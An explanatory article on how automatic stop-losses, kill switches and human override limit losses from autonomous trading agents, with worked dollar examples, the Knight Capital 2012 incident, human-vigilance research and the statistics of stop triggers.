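# Automatic stop-losses and human override for autonomous trading agents

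## What an automatic stop and a human override each do

A trading agent is software that decides on orders in a financial market and sends them, by default without a person approving each one. Some agents follow fixed rules or statistical models. Others, called language-model agents, rely on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to read prices, news and the output of other programs and make the decisions. Either kind can lose a lot of money through a bad decision, a coding fault, a wrong price feed or a misread instruction. The people who run agents limit the damage with automatic rules and human override. Automatic rules stop the trading or close positions when a measure reaches a limit. Human override gives a named person the authority to stop the agent, release an order or restart trading.

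An automatic rule works at any hour and in a fraction of a second, but it reacts only to what its designer thought to measure. A person who is awake and watching the right screen can spot a fault that nobody wrote a rule for, and can tell when bad data has triggered a rule.

### One order, from the agent to the exchange

In a simplified, hypothetical example, an agent trades a single stock in an account with $1 million in cash and a loss limit of 3%, or $30,000. The stock trades at $50, so the account can hold at most 20,000 shares. Once it holds all 20,000, it reaches its loss limit if the stock falls 3%, to $48.50.

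The order starts with a decision by the agent. Robinhood, a US retail broker, lets customers connect an outside AI agent to a dedicated account through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI software operate other services. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the tools that the agent can call to fetch quotes for up to 20 stocks, simulate an order and get warnings, place the order, and cancel it. The simulation is useful, but it is a weak defence against a faulty agent because the agent itself has to call it.

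The agent also picks an order type. A market order buys or sells at once at whatever price is available. A limit order sets the worst acceptable price, and may go unfilled if that price is never available. For example, the agent might send a limit order to buy 2,000 shares at no more than $50.10.

Before that order reaches the exchange, it has to pass pre-trade limits run by the broker or by the trading firm at its own gateway. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for wholesale markets, lists the usual ones: price collars, which reject orders priced too far from the market; maximum order sizes; and position or risk limits tied to profit and loss. These limits sit outside the AI layer, so they apply whatever the model outputs. If orders are capped at 2,000 shares, an agent's mistaken order for 200,000 is rejected. The order cap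 doesn't stop an agent from repeating a valid 2,000-share order, but an exposure cap of 20,000 shares blocks the eleventh.

The exchange then matches the order with a seller. Exchanges also have their own safeguard, the exchange pause, which is a temporary stop or price band for everyone trading a security or a whole market. It responds to the market's price regardless of who is losing money, so the example account can lose its $30,000 in a slow decline that never comes close to triggering a pause.

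Once the account holds shares, the safeguards that monitor losses take over. A stop-loss order is an instruction to close the position once the price reaches a set level, here $48.50. The common form then becomes a market order, which sells at the next available price. If bad news comes overnight and the stock opens at $47.90, the account sells 60 cents below the stop. This difference, called slippage, costs $12,000 on 20,000 shares. A stop-limit order adds a minimum price, which caps the slippage but may leave the shares unsold while the price keeps falling.

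A loss limit is broader than a stop-loss order. It caps the loss of a position, an agent or a whole account, and reaching it triggers whatever action the designer has chosen, which need not be a sale. One common choice is to trigger the kill switch, which immediately cancels the agent's open orders and blocks new ones. A person can also trigger it. A kill switch cannot reverse an order that the exchange has already filled. If it cancels every open order, it also cancels any stop-loss order waiting in the market, leaving the account with 20,000 shares and no stop-loss order to protect them.

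### Halting the agent, selling the position, overriding either

If the price reaches $48.50, the loss limit can trigger either a halt or a liquidation. A halt blocks the agent's new orders and cancels its open ones, but doesn't sell the 20,000 shares. A liquidation sells the shares until none are left.

Under a halt, the account still holds the stock and loses $20,000 for every further dollar the price falls. If the stock recovers to $50, the loss disappears. If it drops to $45, the loss is $100,000. Liquidating at an average of, say, $48.20 fixes the loss at $36,000 in both cases, including $6,000 of slippage. A halt limits what the agent can do next but doesn't reduce the account's exposure to price changes, as a liquidation does. A designer who thinks only of stopping the agent may therefore leave that exposure in place.

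Human override can also work in two directions. In an override to stop, a person halts an agent that the automatic rules would have let continue. Suppose the account is in cash, the price is near $50, and a fault makes the agent buy 2,000 shares and sell them again every ten seconds. With a two-cent gap between the buying and selling prices, each round trip costs $40. No order is too large, and the exposure never exceeds about $100,000. The 3% loss limit would catch the fault only after 750 round trips, a little over two hours. Someone who looked at the trade log after 20 minutes would see at once that something was wrong and could stop the agent at a loss of $4,800. The response time is the time from the start of the fault until the orders have stopped, and each minute of it costs $240 in this example.

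In an override to continue, a person releases an order or restarts an agent that the rules had stopped. For example, a faulty data feed might show the stock at $45 while it trades at $49.80. The loss limit then registers a false $100,000 loss and halts the agent. A person can restart it after checking a second price source.

Stopping an agent that is working properly usually means missing some trades and being exposed to whatever the position does while unattended. Restarting a malfunctioning agent removes the protection just when it is needed, and the possible loss has no obvious limit. This is a reason to let many more people stop an agent than restart it, and to escalate restart decisions to a named person with more authority under a written procedure.

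### Three places to put the person

In the most cautious arrangement, a person approves every order and so acts as one more pre-trade limit. Several retail brokers work this way. Charles Schwab's *Schwab Announces Platform Enhancements Including MCP Server* describes a pilot in which clients can prepare, place and manage trades through Anthropic's Claude, with the client "in-the-loop". The Paypers' *etoro rolls out AI connectors for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok* reports that the assistant at eToro can propose actions and the user must approve each one. Software that always waits for approval only recommends and prepares orders, so strictly speaking it falls outside the definition of a trading agent. It becomes one when the customer switches the approvals off, which some brokers allow.

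Under the second arrangement, the agent sends ordinary orders by itself, and people approve anything outside set bounds. In the example account, orders of up to 2,000 shares would go straight through, and the system would hold a larger one for review, whereas a plain pre-trade limit would reject it. This saves a great deal of human attention but depends entirely on the bounds. The agent that buys and sells the same shares every ten seconds never triggers a review.

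In the third arrangement, the person watches and can stop the agent. In October 2026 Interactive Brokers, a large online broker, introduced a service in which a connected AI can submit orders without the client approving each one, inside a separately funded "AI Partition" of the account. The firm's older AI Integration still has the client review and submit every order. One sample instruction for the new service tells the AI to send a brief whenever a position falls more than 7% from its 20-day high. This alert doesn't close the position, and it relies on the agent to report on its own position.

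The quality of monitoring depends on who does it, and at Robinhood that is the customer. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* states that the firm does not control, supervise or monitor the connected agents. Its *Agentic Trading overview* warns that AI-driven strategies may move quickly and be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". If the customer goes to bed with the agent running, the third arrangement involves no human until morning, and the only protection overnight is whatever automatic limits the account has.

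In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave on 30 June as a deputy governor of the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) said that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was unlikely to be realistic. She raised the idea of market-wide guardrails, analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches, in case faulty AI models cause a meltdown. Adoni (2026), in *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, counted ten major brokers and platforms with agent connections and found that nine allow Claude. A flaw in one popular model could therefore affect thousands of accounts at once, even if each stayed within its own limits.

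### Milliseconds and minutes

"Algorithmic trading" covers software that runs at very different speeds, and the speed determines how much a person watching it can do. A conventional execution algorithm takes a decision made by a person or another system, such as to buy 20,000 shares, and works out how to carry it out without pushing the price up. It splits the order into small pieces and times them, reacting to the market in milliseconds. FMSB describes a version that aims for the day's volume-weighted average price (the average price of all trades, with larger trades counting for more). AI models may forecast price and volume for it, while ordinary code splits and schedules the order.

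A language-model agent takes seconds to minutes to decide what to trade. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, describes the usual loop, in which the agent gathers market data and news, retrieves what it has stored from earlier trades, reasons its way to a candidate action, checks it, and turns it into an order under risk limits. The result of the trade feeds into the next round. Each pass can involve several calls to the model, and the survey lists latency, the delay between input and action, among the main bottlenecks. In an FMSB case study of a currency dealer, a language model turns news and analyst reports into sentiment signals, but the dealer keeps that output several steps away from any client or trading venue because the model is too slow.

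The faster an agent trades, the less time a person has to stop it. With the fault from the example, an agent making one round trip every ten seconds would take two hours to lose $30,000. A conventional algorithm with the same fault, making ten round trips a second, would lose that much in 75 seconds if the gap between buying and selling prices stayed at two cents. A person can't reliably read a log, understand it and press a button in that time.

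A language-model agent can still trade too fast for a human to intervene. The model may take a minute to decide, but if it then hands a large order to a fast execution algorithm, the orders go out at the algorithm's speed.

### Who uses agents for what in 2026

Trading firms and retail customers are in quite different positions. In its February 2026 review, based on discussions with practitioners across its membership, FMSB found AI mostly in small modules that feed price forecasts, liquidity measures and recommendations on where to send an order into larger, conventional trading systems. None of the market-facing systems was fully autonomous, and human traders could intervene in all of them, as European rules on algorithmic trading require. Generative AI, which includes language models, was not understood to be in use for direct trading. The review includes an illustrative scenario in which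 two dealers let learning agents set bond quotes with limited human input.

This is the industry's description of itself, and its members have an interest in appearing well supervised. The Bank of England's account does not independently confirm it. Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, but the source in her footnote is the FMSB review. That review is now eight months old, and Breeden added that the picture could change quickly.

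Retail brokers have moved faster. Customers could already run automated strategies through third-party bots, which typically sat on top of brokers, according to Finance Magnates' *Robinhood Launches AI Agent Accounts for Automated Trading and Payments*. In 2026 brokers began to open accounts to agents. Robinhood (2026) did so on 27 May, with spending controls, limited account access and a way to disable an agent instantly. By early July, according to The Information, its customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts, equal to about 0.25% of its 27.7 million customers. On 29 September Robinhood (2026) put the number at over 150,000 and announced agents built into its own app. By default, customers must approve each trade these agents make, but they can switch that requirement off at any time. The comparison site Finder reports that the approval setting for outside agents has not yet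 reached every customer. Robinhood also plans "Loops", standing instructions that an agent carries out around the clock. Adoni lists IG, eToro and ThinkMarkets among the other brokers with agent connections, along with MetaQuotes and Spotware, whose platforms many smaller brokers use.

How much these agents trade is harder to establish. Robinhood reports almost 30 million tool uses a day, or about 200 for every account opened. But a tool use is not the same as an order, since most of the tools on the broker's published list only look something up, such as a quote, a balance or a past order. An agent that checks a few prices every half hour would reach 200 uses a day without placing an order. The Information found that some customers seem to use their agent accounts mainly for research. The chief executive of ThinkMarkets told Adoni much the same about his clients, though he also sees the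 trading volume from agents rising.

Other figures are even less informative about orders. eToro's survey found that 56% of retail investors use or are open to using AI tools to help select or adjust investments, a group that includes anyone who would ask ChatGPT about a stock. A Deloitte survey cited by Finance Magnates found that only 21% of organisations had mature frameworks for governing AI, but it did not count trades. The research literature is no guide to deployment either. Xia and colleagues reviewed 185 studies. In 80 of them, a system produced tradable actions that the researchers tested in a backtest (a replay of past prices), a simulation, a benchmark or live trading. Only 47 of the 80 reported explicit transaction costs. An agent like the one in the example, which loses $40 on every round trip, would look harmless in a test that left those costs out.

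## Working out how much time a person has to act

How long a person has depends on how fast the agent is losing money and how much the account can afford to lose. The basic formula is:

loss before the stop = loss rate × response time

Dividing the loss limit by the loss rate gives the deadline for a person to act. The $1 million account from the last section has a loss limit of $30,000. The agent stuck buying and selling the same shares loses $240 a minute, so the deadline is 125 minutes. The fast algorithm with the same fault loses $24,000 a minute, which shortens the deadline to 75 seconds.

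### The five parts of a response

Most of a person's response time passes before they reach for the override button. The minutes in this table are hypothetical and are for an account owner who is awake and has a phone nearby.

| Part | When it ends | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A measurement shows that something is wrong | 5 |
| Notification | The right person has seen the alert | 1 |
| Understanding | That person can tell the fault from ordinary trading | 8 |
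| Decision | Someone with the authority chooses to stop the agent | 2 |
| Effect | The agent's orders have stopped | 1 |

Detection takes five minutes here in the worst case, because a program counts the agent's trades every five minutes and the fault could start just after a count. The total is 17 minutes, which costs $4,080 at $240 a minute. The account can easily cover that, but at $24,000 a minute the cost would be $408,000.

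Counting trades every second would cut detection time to almost nothing, and a louder alarm might save half a minute of notification, but neither would shorten the eight minutes a person needs to understand the problem. An automatic halt removes the notification, understanding and decision stages. If detecting the problem and putting the halt into effect then take a second each, the fast algorithm loses about $800. But because nobody checks the cause first, the halt will sometimes stop an agent that was working properly.

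The formula assumes a steady loss rate, which is reasonable for repeated round trips. A fault that builds up a position is worse, because each minute adds to the amount at risk. Suppose an agent wrongly buys $100,000 of stock a minute while the price falls by 0.1% a minute. After T minutes it has lost about $50 × T², which is $1,250 after five minutes and $5,000 after ten, so doubling the response time quadruples the loss. By the tenth minute the account is fully invested and losing $1,000 a minute even if the agent buys nothing more. For this kind of fault, a designer should calculate the deadline from the loss rate at the end of the response, because the rate at the start greatly understates the loss.

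### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker-dealer that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. One morning in 2012, its order router ran out of control for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, set out its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied them. No language model was involved, but the response can be divided into the same five parts.

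Days earlier, starting on 27 July, Knight had installed new code in stages on the eight servers of its router, which split large "parent" orders into small "child" orders and sent them to trading venues. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the counter that signaled when a parent order was complete, without retesting Power Peg, so the function would keep sending child orders indefinitely if triggered.

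At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began emailing a group of staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The firm therefore had 89 minutes to find the fault before the runaway orders began. The SEC concluded that a procedure for feeding these messages into Knight's monitoring could have prevented the event.

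At 9:30 the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth began sending child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but this never reached the router. The resulting positions built up in the "33 Account", where Knight temporarily held trades that its systems could not match to an order.

Senior staff noticed the new positions at the open, but the account held positions from several sources, and staff could not quickly work out where the new ones came from. Their main monitoring screen produced no automatic alerts and fell behind when volume was high. It also did not display the account limits, so anyone looking at it had to remember each limit to know that the firm had broken one.

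The 33 Account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. Over the 45 minutes, the firm built up $3.5 billion in net long positions and $3.15 billion in net short positions, an average of about $148 million a minute. At that pace, the account would have passed its limit in the first second. One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their loss limits, so the firm knew how to build such a control.

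Knight had no rule for halting the router when the router itself malfunctioned, and no supervisory procedures for responding to an incident. The technology team tried to diagnose the fault while the system kept sending orders. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. Power Peg was still on those servers, so new parent orders began to activate it there too.

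The order does not give times for the steps between the market open and the end of the 45 minutes, so we cannot tell how much of the damage came after the attempted repair. By the end, 212 customer orders had led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Dividing $460 million by 45 minutes gives an average loss of about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. This is only a rough guide because the $460 million is what Knight ultimately lost on the positions, possibly including some losses after the orders had stopped. The loss also probably grew faster as the fault spread and Knight's own trades moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading volume and the price moved by more than 10%. At the average rate, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case, according to the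 SEC (2013), about as much as it lost in 70 seconds at the average rate.

Knight had a warning the previous October, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not examine more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders. The SEC's remedy for the decision stage was to give technology staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. With such guidance, they could have disconnected the system first and looked for the bug once it was no longer losing money.

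### How well people watch, and how fast they take over

Experiments going back to the 1940s suggest that people are poor at watching for rare faults, even when watching is their whole job, so Knight's staff may not be fully to blame for ignoring 97 emails.

In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (Mackworth, 1948), volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial one step a second. They had to press a key when the pointer jumped two steps, which happened about a dozen times in each half hour. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

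People also learn to stop checking a system that usually works. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested non-pilots in a flight simulation. The volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the gauges, and they had to catch the faults it missed. They caught about 33% of these when the system's reliability was constant and about 82% when it varied. The effect disappeared when monitoring was their only task. Someone who supervises a dependable trading agent while doing another job may therefore miss many of its failures.

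Taking over also takes time, even after a clear request. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control at 70 miles an hour in non-emergency situations. They took about 2 to 26 seconds. Drivers generally took longer when they had been busy with another task. A time limit based on the average driver would be too short for slower drivers.

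None of these experiments involved trading, so their numbers do not carry over directly. Mackworth's volunteers had a signal every few minutes, whereas the owner of a sound agent may wait months for the first real fault, and staying alert for that long is probably harder. A driver taking the wheel can see the road, but someone woken by a trading alert has to log in, find the positions and work out what the agent has been doing. The eight minutes the table allows for understanding could easily be too few, and the only way to find out is to time people in drills, including at inconvenient hours.

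It is also hard to work out why a language-model agent acted. FMSB notes that the reasons behind advanced models' output can be hard to interpret, and that reduced transparency could slow the detection, escalation and containment of problems. A language model can readily generate a written reason for a trade, but if the person on duty has to judge whether that reason is sound before stopping the agent, this becomes the longest part of the response. A rule that allows anyone to stop the agent before reading its explanation avoids this delay.

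### What it costs to approve every order

Requiring a person to approve each order lets them stop a faulty one before it reaches the market. But their time is still limited, because the price moves while the order waits and there may be more orders than they can read.

The usual measure of how much a price moves is its volatility, the standard deviation of its returns. If price changes are independent from one minute to the next, volatility grows with the square root of time. A US trading year has about 252 days of 390 minutes, or 98,280 minutes. For a stock with 40% annual volatility:

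- over one minute, 40% ÷ √98,280 ≈ 0.13%
- over five minutes, 0.13% × √5 ≈ 0.29%

For the example agent's order of 2,000 shares at $50, worth $100,000, the typical price movement comes to about $130 over a one-minute wait and $290 over five minutes. The price is as likely to move in the buyer's favour as against it, so if the agent has no skill at predicting prices, the average cost of waiting is close to zero.

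Delay reduces the profit of an agent with some skill, because the price tends to move the way the agent predicted before the approval arrives. Limit orders make this worse. Suppose the agent proposes to buy at no more than $50.10 when the stock is at $50. If price changes follow a normal distribution, the price has roughly a 6% chance of being above the limit after one minute and a 24% chance after five. The order fails when the price has risen above the limit, which is when the customer would most have liked to buy, but still goes through whenever the price has fallen.

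A 0.29% movement matters little to someone who buys a few stocks a month, because buying the wrong company's stock or adding a zero to the order would do far more damage. It matters a great deal to an agent that expects to gain 0.1% on each trade.

Reviewers' attention is also limited. Suppose a group of agents produces 120 proposals an hour, and a careful review takes 45 seconds. That is 5,400 seconds of work an hour, which requires 1.5 reviewers. One reviewer gets through 80 proposals an hour and falls 40 behind. After three hours the backlog is 120, and a new proposal waits 90 minutes. The same stock typically moves by about 1.2% in that time, so the reviewer is approving trades based on outdated prices.

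Two reviewers can handle the average load, but proposals rarely arrive evenly. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and exponentially distributed review times averaging 45 seconds, a proposal waits about 58 seconds on average before a reviewer opens it. A news story that prompts many agents to submit proposals at once would create a much longer queue when prices are moving fastest.

An overloaded reviewer can also keep up by reading less. Reviewing all 120 proposals at 30 seconds each takes one person a full hour, with no breaks and no extra time for a difficult case. Five seconds each is easy to sustain, but the resulting approvals are worth very little. People also click through warnings, as a Citigroup trader did in 2022 before sending a hugely oversized order. A firm that relies on approval should therefore track how long reviewers spend on each proposal and how many they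 reject, because a log of approvals doesn't show whether anyone read the proposals.

### Why language-model agents change the timing

Language-model agents are slow enough that a person could conceivably approve each order. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) timed TradingAgents, a widely used open-source design in which language models in roles such as analyst, researcher and risk manager debate before a trade. Its fastest configuration, which used the smallest supported model, took a median of more than 240 seconds per decision over five runs. They compare this with typical delays of less than 0.1 seconds for algorithmic trading and about 10 seconds even for trading on a daily horizon.

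An agent that makes one decision every four minutes produces at most 15 proposals an hour. Reviewing them at 45 seconds each takes a little over 11 minutes, so one person could review the proposals of five such agents. The actual load would be lighter because many decisions are to do nothing. A simpler agent that calls its model once may answer in seconds and would use up the reviewer's time much faster.

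Four hundred agents could produce 6,000 proposals an hour, enough to need 75 reviewers. If one headline led all 400 to propose a sale in the same four-minute cycle, a single reviewer would need five hours to read the proposals. The AFM's *Human involvement and clear responsibility crucial when deploying AI in capital markets* (2026), a statement from the Dutch markets regulator, warns that one fake report could in theory trigger hundreds of algorithms within seconds.

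At retail brokers, by contrast, each customer reviews only their own agent, so the 150,000 agent accounts at Robinhood could in principle have 150,000 reviewers. But an agent making 15 proposals an hour would send its owner almost 100 approval requests in a trading day, and customers would have an obvious reason to switch the approvals off.

If the only way to halt an agent is to tell its model to stop and wait for it to finish reasoning, stopping may take more than four minutes. In 2000, a fake press release wiped $2.2 billion off the value of Emulex, a technology company, within 16 minutes, enough time for a TradingAgents-style system to finish at most four decisions. A faster model would not solve this problem, and in Wang and Saxena's simulated market, agents that decided more often made a crash deeper. The stop has to bypass the model so that the model's speed doesn't affect it.

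The time an agent spends reasoning also adds to the age of the prices behind an approved order. If the agent takes four minutes to reach a proposal and its owner takes five to approve it, the order is based on prices that are nine minutes old. A stock with 40% annual volatility typically moves about 0.38% in that time. A broker can show the owner the current price beside the one the agent used, and let old proposals expire.

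### The dispute over approving each order

Breeden was discussing payments and shopping as well as trading when she said that having a human in the loop for all agent actions was unlikely to be realistic. She argued that regulators had not designed their frameworks for autonomous agents, and that more sophisticated governance and accountability might have to replace some human oversight. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* described this as a potential shift, after the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough.

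In February, Jakubowski (2026) reported in *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* that industry participants had told the Bank of England that the model was failing as the use of AI grew. In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank and at the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, considered retaining overall accountability more important than keeping a human in the loop.

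In The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), Jessica Rusu, chief data officer of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), named "the ability for something to be done at pace" as a main source of new risk. She said the FCA would use existing rules to hold senior managers responsible. The FCA's *The Mills Review* says that as firms move from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them, the risk shifts from harm within one firm towards harm across the whole financial system. A person approving one firm's orders cannot see this wider harm building up.

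Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, also warned in November that autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits and investments. This could leave firms and regulators less time to respond, even if every agent worked as intended. The article also cites an October survey by the Bank and the FCA. Of the financial firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still made, 46% let agents act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These categories overlap and cover all financial services, so they do not show how many firms let agents trade, but they suggest that most firms keep people in charge of at least some decisions and that far fewer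 have given agents broad freedom.

On the other side, the AFM holds that "visible human oversight" and clear responsibilities safeguard confidence in the market. It lets firms decide where to use the technology, what limits apply and how to intervene. FMSB's members want every model to have a named human owner, alerts, and both manual and automated means of intervention, and they don't expect to hand supervision to AI soon. Neither body asks for a person to approve each order. The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest, because a person can supervise an agent and answer for it without approving each trade.

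Some brokers, such as Schwab and eToro, still require approval before a trade. Business Quarter lists authorisation, accountability, liability and compensation among the questions that remain open when an automated transaction goes wrong. Approval answers these at least partly, because it establishes in advance whose decision the trade was. The timing also matters because, as Wang and Saxena point out, an executed order settles before any human review can undo it.

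Their ratings of 15 academic trading systems are weak evidence for approval because they show little about how many bad orders a human reviewer would catch. Alpha-GPT 2.0 keeps a person involved and is among the designs rated most secure, but it earned its best security ratings for its curated inputs and lack of a live market connection.

Accountability is a weak substitute for a fast stop. Knight's chief executive signed the firm's annual certification of its risk controls in March 2012, less than five months before the loss. The SEC later found the certification defective, but even a perfect one would not have disconnected the router. Holding a named manager responsible gives that person a good reason to install an automatic stop before a failure, but it can't halt trading during one, which in Knight's case lasted 45 minutes.

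The Bank's position is therefore hard to dispute for trading at any real volume, because limited reviewer capacity alone rules out a careful review of every order. Human approval still makes sense for a retail customer whose agent proposes a few trades a week, and for unusual orders in a larger operation.

### Deciding which stops must be automatic

The time available to stop a faulty agent is the loss the account can bear divided by the worst plausible loss rate. If people's slowest response in drills, measured from the start of the fault until the orders have stopped, takes longer than that, the stop must be automatic.

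For the example account, a 17-minute response and a $30,000 limit give a threshold of about $1,765 a minute. A person has time to deal with a fault that loses money more slowly than that, but an automatic rule has to catch anything faster. If the agent keeps trading while its owner sleeps for eight hours, the threshold falls to $62.50 a minute. The slow fault that looked harmless in the afternoon, at $240 a minute, would lose more than $115,000 by morning. Either the automatic rule has to catch this fault as well, or the agent has to stop when its owner goes to bed.

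Requiring a person to approve orders in advance is worthwhile when a mistaken order could cost far more than the delay, and when reviewers can read every proposal properly at the busiest time of day. The system should cancel any proposal that nobody answers, because treating silence as consent would remove the safeguard whenever the reviewer is overloaded or asleep.

People have more time to decide whether to restart an agent, because a halted agent sends no orders. They can spend an hour on the logs if they need to, provided somebody has dealt with the positions the agent left open.

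## Setting the automatic trigger

With a human response time of 17 minutes, the example account needs an automatic rule for any fault that loses more than about $1,765 a minute. The designer has to choose what the rule measures and the level at which it acts. The level is harder to choose, because ordinary price movements will repeatedly stop a working agent if it is too tight, and a faulty agent will lose more money before it stops if it is too loose.

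### What a trigger can measure

| Trigger | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a holding | A fall in the value of what the agent holds | Losses from repeated trading at a steady price |
| Profit and loss | Any fault that has already cost enough money | A runaway agent that has not yet lost money |
| Fall from the account's peak | Slow losses over many days | Risk that has not yet turned into a loss |
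| Position size | Runaway buying or short selling | Repeated trades that leave the position small |
| Order rate | Loops and duplicated orders | One huge order, or a slow series of bad ones |
| Stale or conflicting data | Frozen or wrong price feeds | Bad decisions based on good data |

A loss trigger is the most general of these because it responds to any fault that costs money, but it acts late. Suppose a fault makes the agent buy $100,000 of one stock a minute at a steady price of $50, paying one cent a share above the midpoint between the buying and selling prices. After ten minutes the agent has put its whole $1 million into the stock and lost $200, far below the $30,000 loss limit. A cap of 12,000 shares would have stopped the buying after six minutes. At Knight Capital's average rate of loss, a $2 million loss limit would have taken about 12 seconds to act, far longer than a working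 $2 million position limit would have.

Neither kind of limit does much to stop the agent that buys and sells the same 2,000 shares every ten seconds. Because it sends 12 orders a minute, a limit of ten orders in five minutes would stop it at the eleventh order, 50 seconds after the fault began, when it had lost about $200.

Another gap is that a daily loss limit resets every morning. An agent that loses 2% a day never reaches a 3% daily limit, yet after ten days it has lost 18% of the account. A 3% limit on the fall from the account's peak would stop it on the second day. That limit would also stop an agent that had grown a $1 million account to $1.1 million and then fallen back to $1.067 million, even though the account would still be up $67,000.

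Position limits can cover the number of holdings as well as their size. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) reports on 24 runs of trading agents limited to five open positions. The agents kept to the limit in 23 runs and breached it for a sustained period in one. An average across all runs would have hidden that breach, so the trigger has to check each agent separately.

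A data trigger can halt the agent before it makes a bad decision. It fires when the latest price is too old or when two price sources disagree by more than a set amount. A language-model agent will not reliably stop itself when its data is faulty. *LiveOption* (2026), a benchmark for agents that trade options, tested three models by removing one kind of input at a time. Without certain market measures, the agents nearly stopped trading, and completed trades per session fell from 29.5 to 4.4. But when they lost the record of their own portfolio, their average maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak) rose from 4.4% to 12.4%.

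### How often chance alone reaches a stop

A stop can trigger when nothing is wrong, simply because prices move. If the price has no drift, meaning no tendency to rise or fall, the chance that it touches a stop at distance L within time T is:

chance of touching = 2Φ(−L ÷ (σ√T))

Here σ is the daily volatility, T is the number of days, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. The factor of 2 appears because a driftless price that has touched the stop is equally likely to end the period above or below it. The price is therefore twice as likely to touch the stop as to end the period below it.

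With 2% daily volatility, a 3% stop is 1.5 standard deviations away over one day, and 2Φ(−1.5) is about 13%. A 5% stop is 2.5 standard deviations away, which gives about 1.2%. The chances rise quickly when the agent holds the position for longer:

| Stop distance | 1 day | 5 days | 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 13% | 50% | 74% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 26% | 58% |
| 8% | under 0.01% | 7% | 37% |
| 10% | almost zero | 2.5% | 26% |

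A 3% stop on this stock is therefore more likely than not to trigger within a month even if the agent is sound. If the designer measures the 3% from the day's high so far instead of the opening price, the one-day chance doubles to about 27%, because every new high raises the stop.

The formula assumes that volatility is constant, that the price moves continuously, and that a program checks it at every instant. *Stop-loss and Investment Returns* (Acar and Toffel, 2000) uses a similar random-walk model with a drift added. An upward drift makes a stop on a purchase slightly less likely to trigger, though the difference is tiny over a single day.

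Real returns have fatter tails than a normal distribution, with more quiet days and more extreme ones. Suppose volatility varies from day to day so that daily returns follow a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a common way to model fat tails, with the same 2% standard deviation. The one-day chance of touching a 3% stop falls to about 10%, while the chance for a 5% stop doubles to 2.4%. The chance for a 10% stop rises from one day in 1.7 million to about one day in 470. The normal formula is reasonably accurate for stops close to the price but badly understates how often distant ones trigger.

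A stop-loss triggers less often when the program checks the price periodically instead of continuously. A program that checks only the closing price triggers a 3% stop on 6.7% of days, half as often as continuous checking, because it misses every fall that reverses before the close. Checking every five minutes triggers the stop on about 11.7% of days. However, by the time a periodic check finds the price below the stop, it may be well below.

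A stop at a fixed percentage is also much more likely to be triggered by chance in a volatile market than in a calm one. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, recorded 6,400 closed positions by language-model agents trading perpetual futures, mostly on cryptocurrencies and mostly in paper accounts with live prices. They sorted the positions into six groups by the market's recent volatility, which ran from about 0.31% an hour in the calmest group to 1.75% in the most volatile. Median leverage was five times in every group. At those volatilities, chance alone would take the price to a 3% stop within 24 hours about 5% of the time in the calmest group and 73% of the time in the most volatile. Setting the stop at a multiple of volatility, such as 2.5 standard deviations, keeps the rate of false stops roughly the same across markets.

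### Why a stop usually lowers the average return

Many people use stops in the hope of earning more, by getting out of losing positions early. Kaminski and Lo (2014), in *When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?*, worked out when that hope is justified. Their rule adds up a strategy's returns over a recent window. If the total falls below a threshold, the investor moves all the money to a safe asset, and moves it back after a single period with a good enough return. They call the resulting change in average return the stopping premium:

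stopping premium = share of time stopped out × (safe return − strategy's average return while stopped out)

The stop makes a difference only while the money is out of the strategy. It helps if the strategy would have earned less than the safe asset during those periods.

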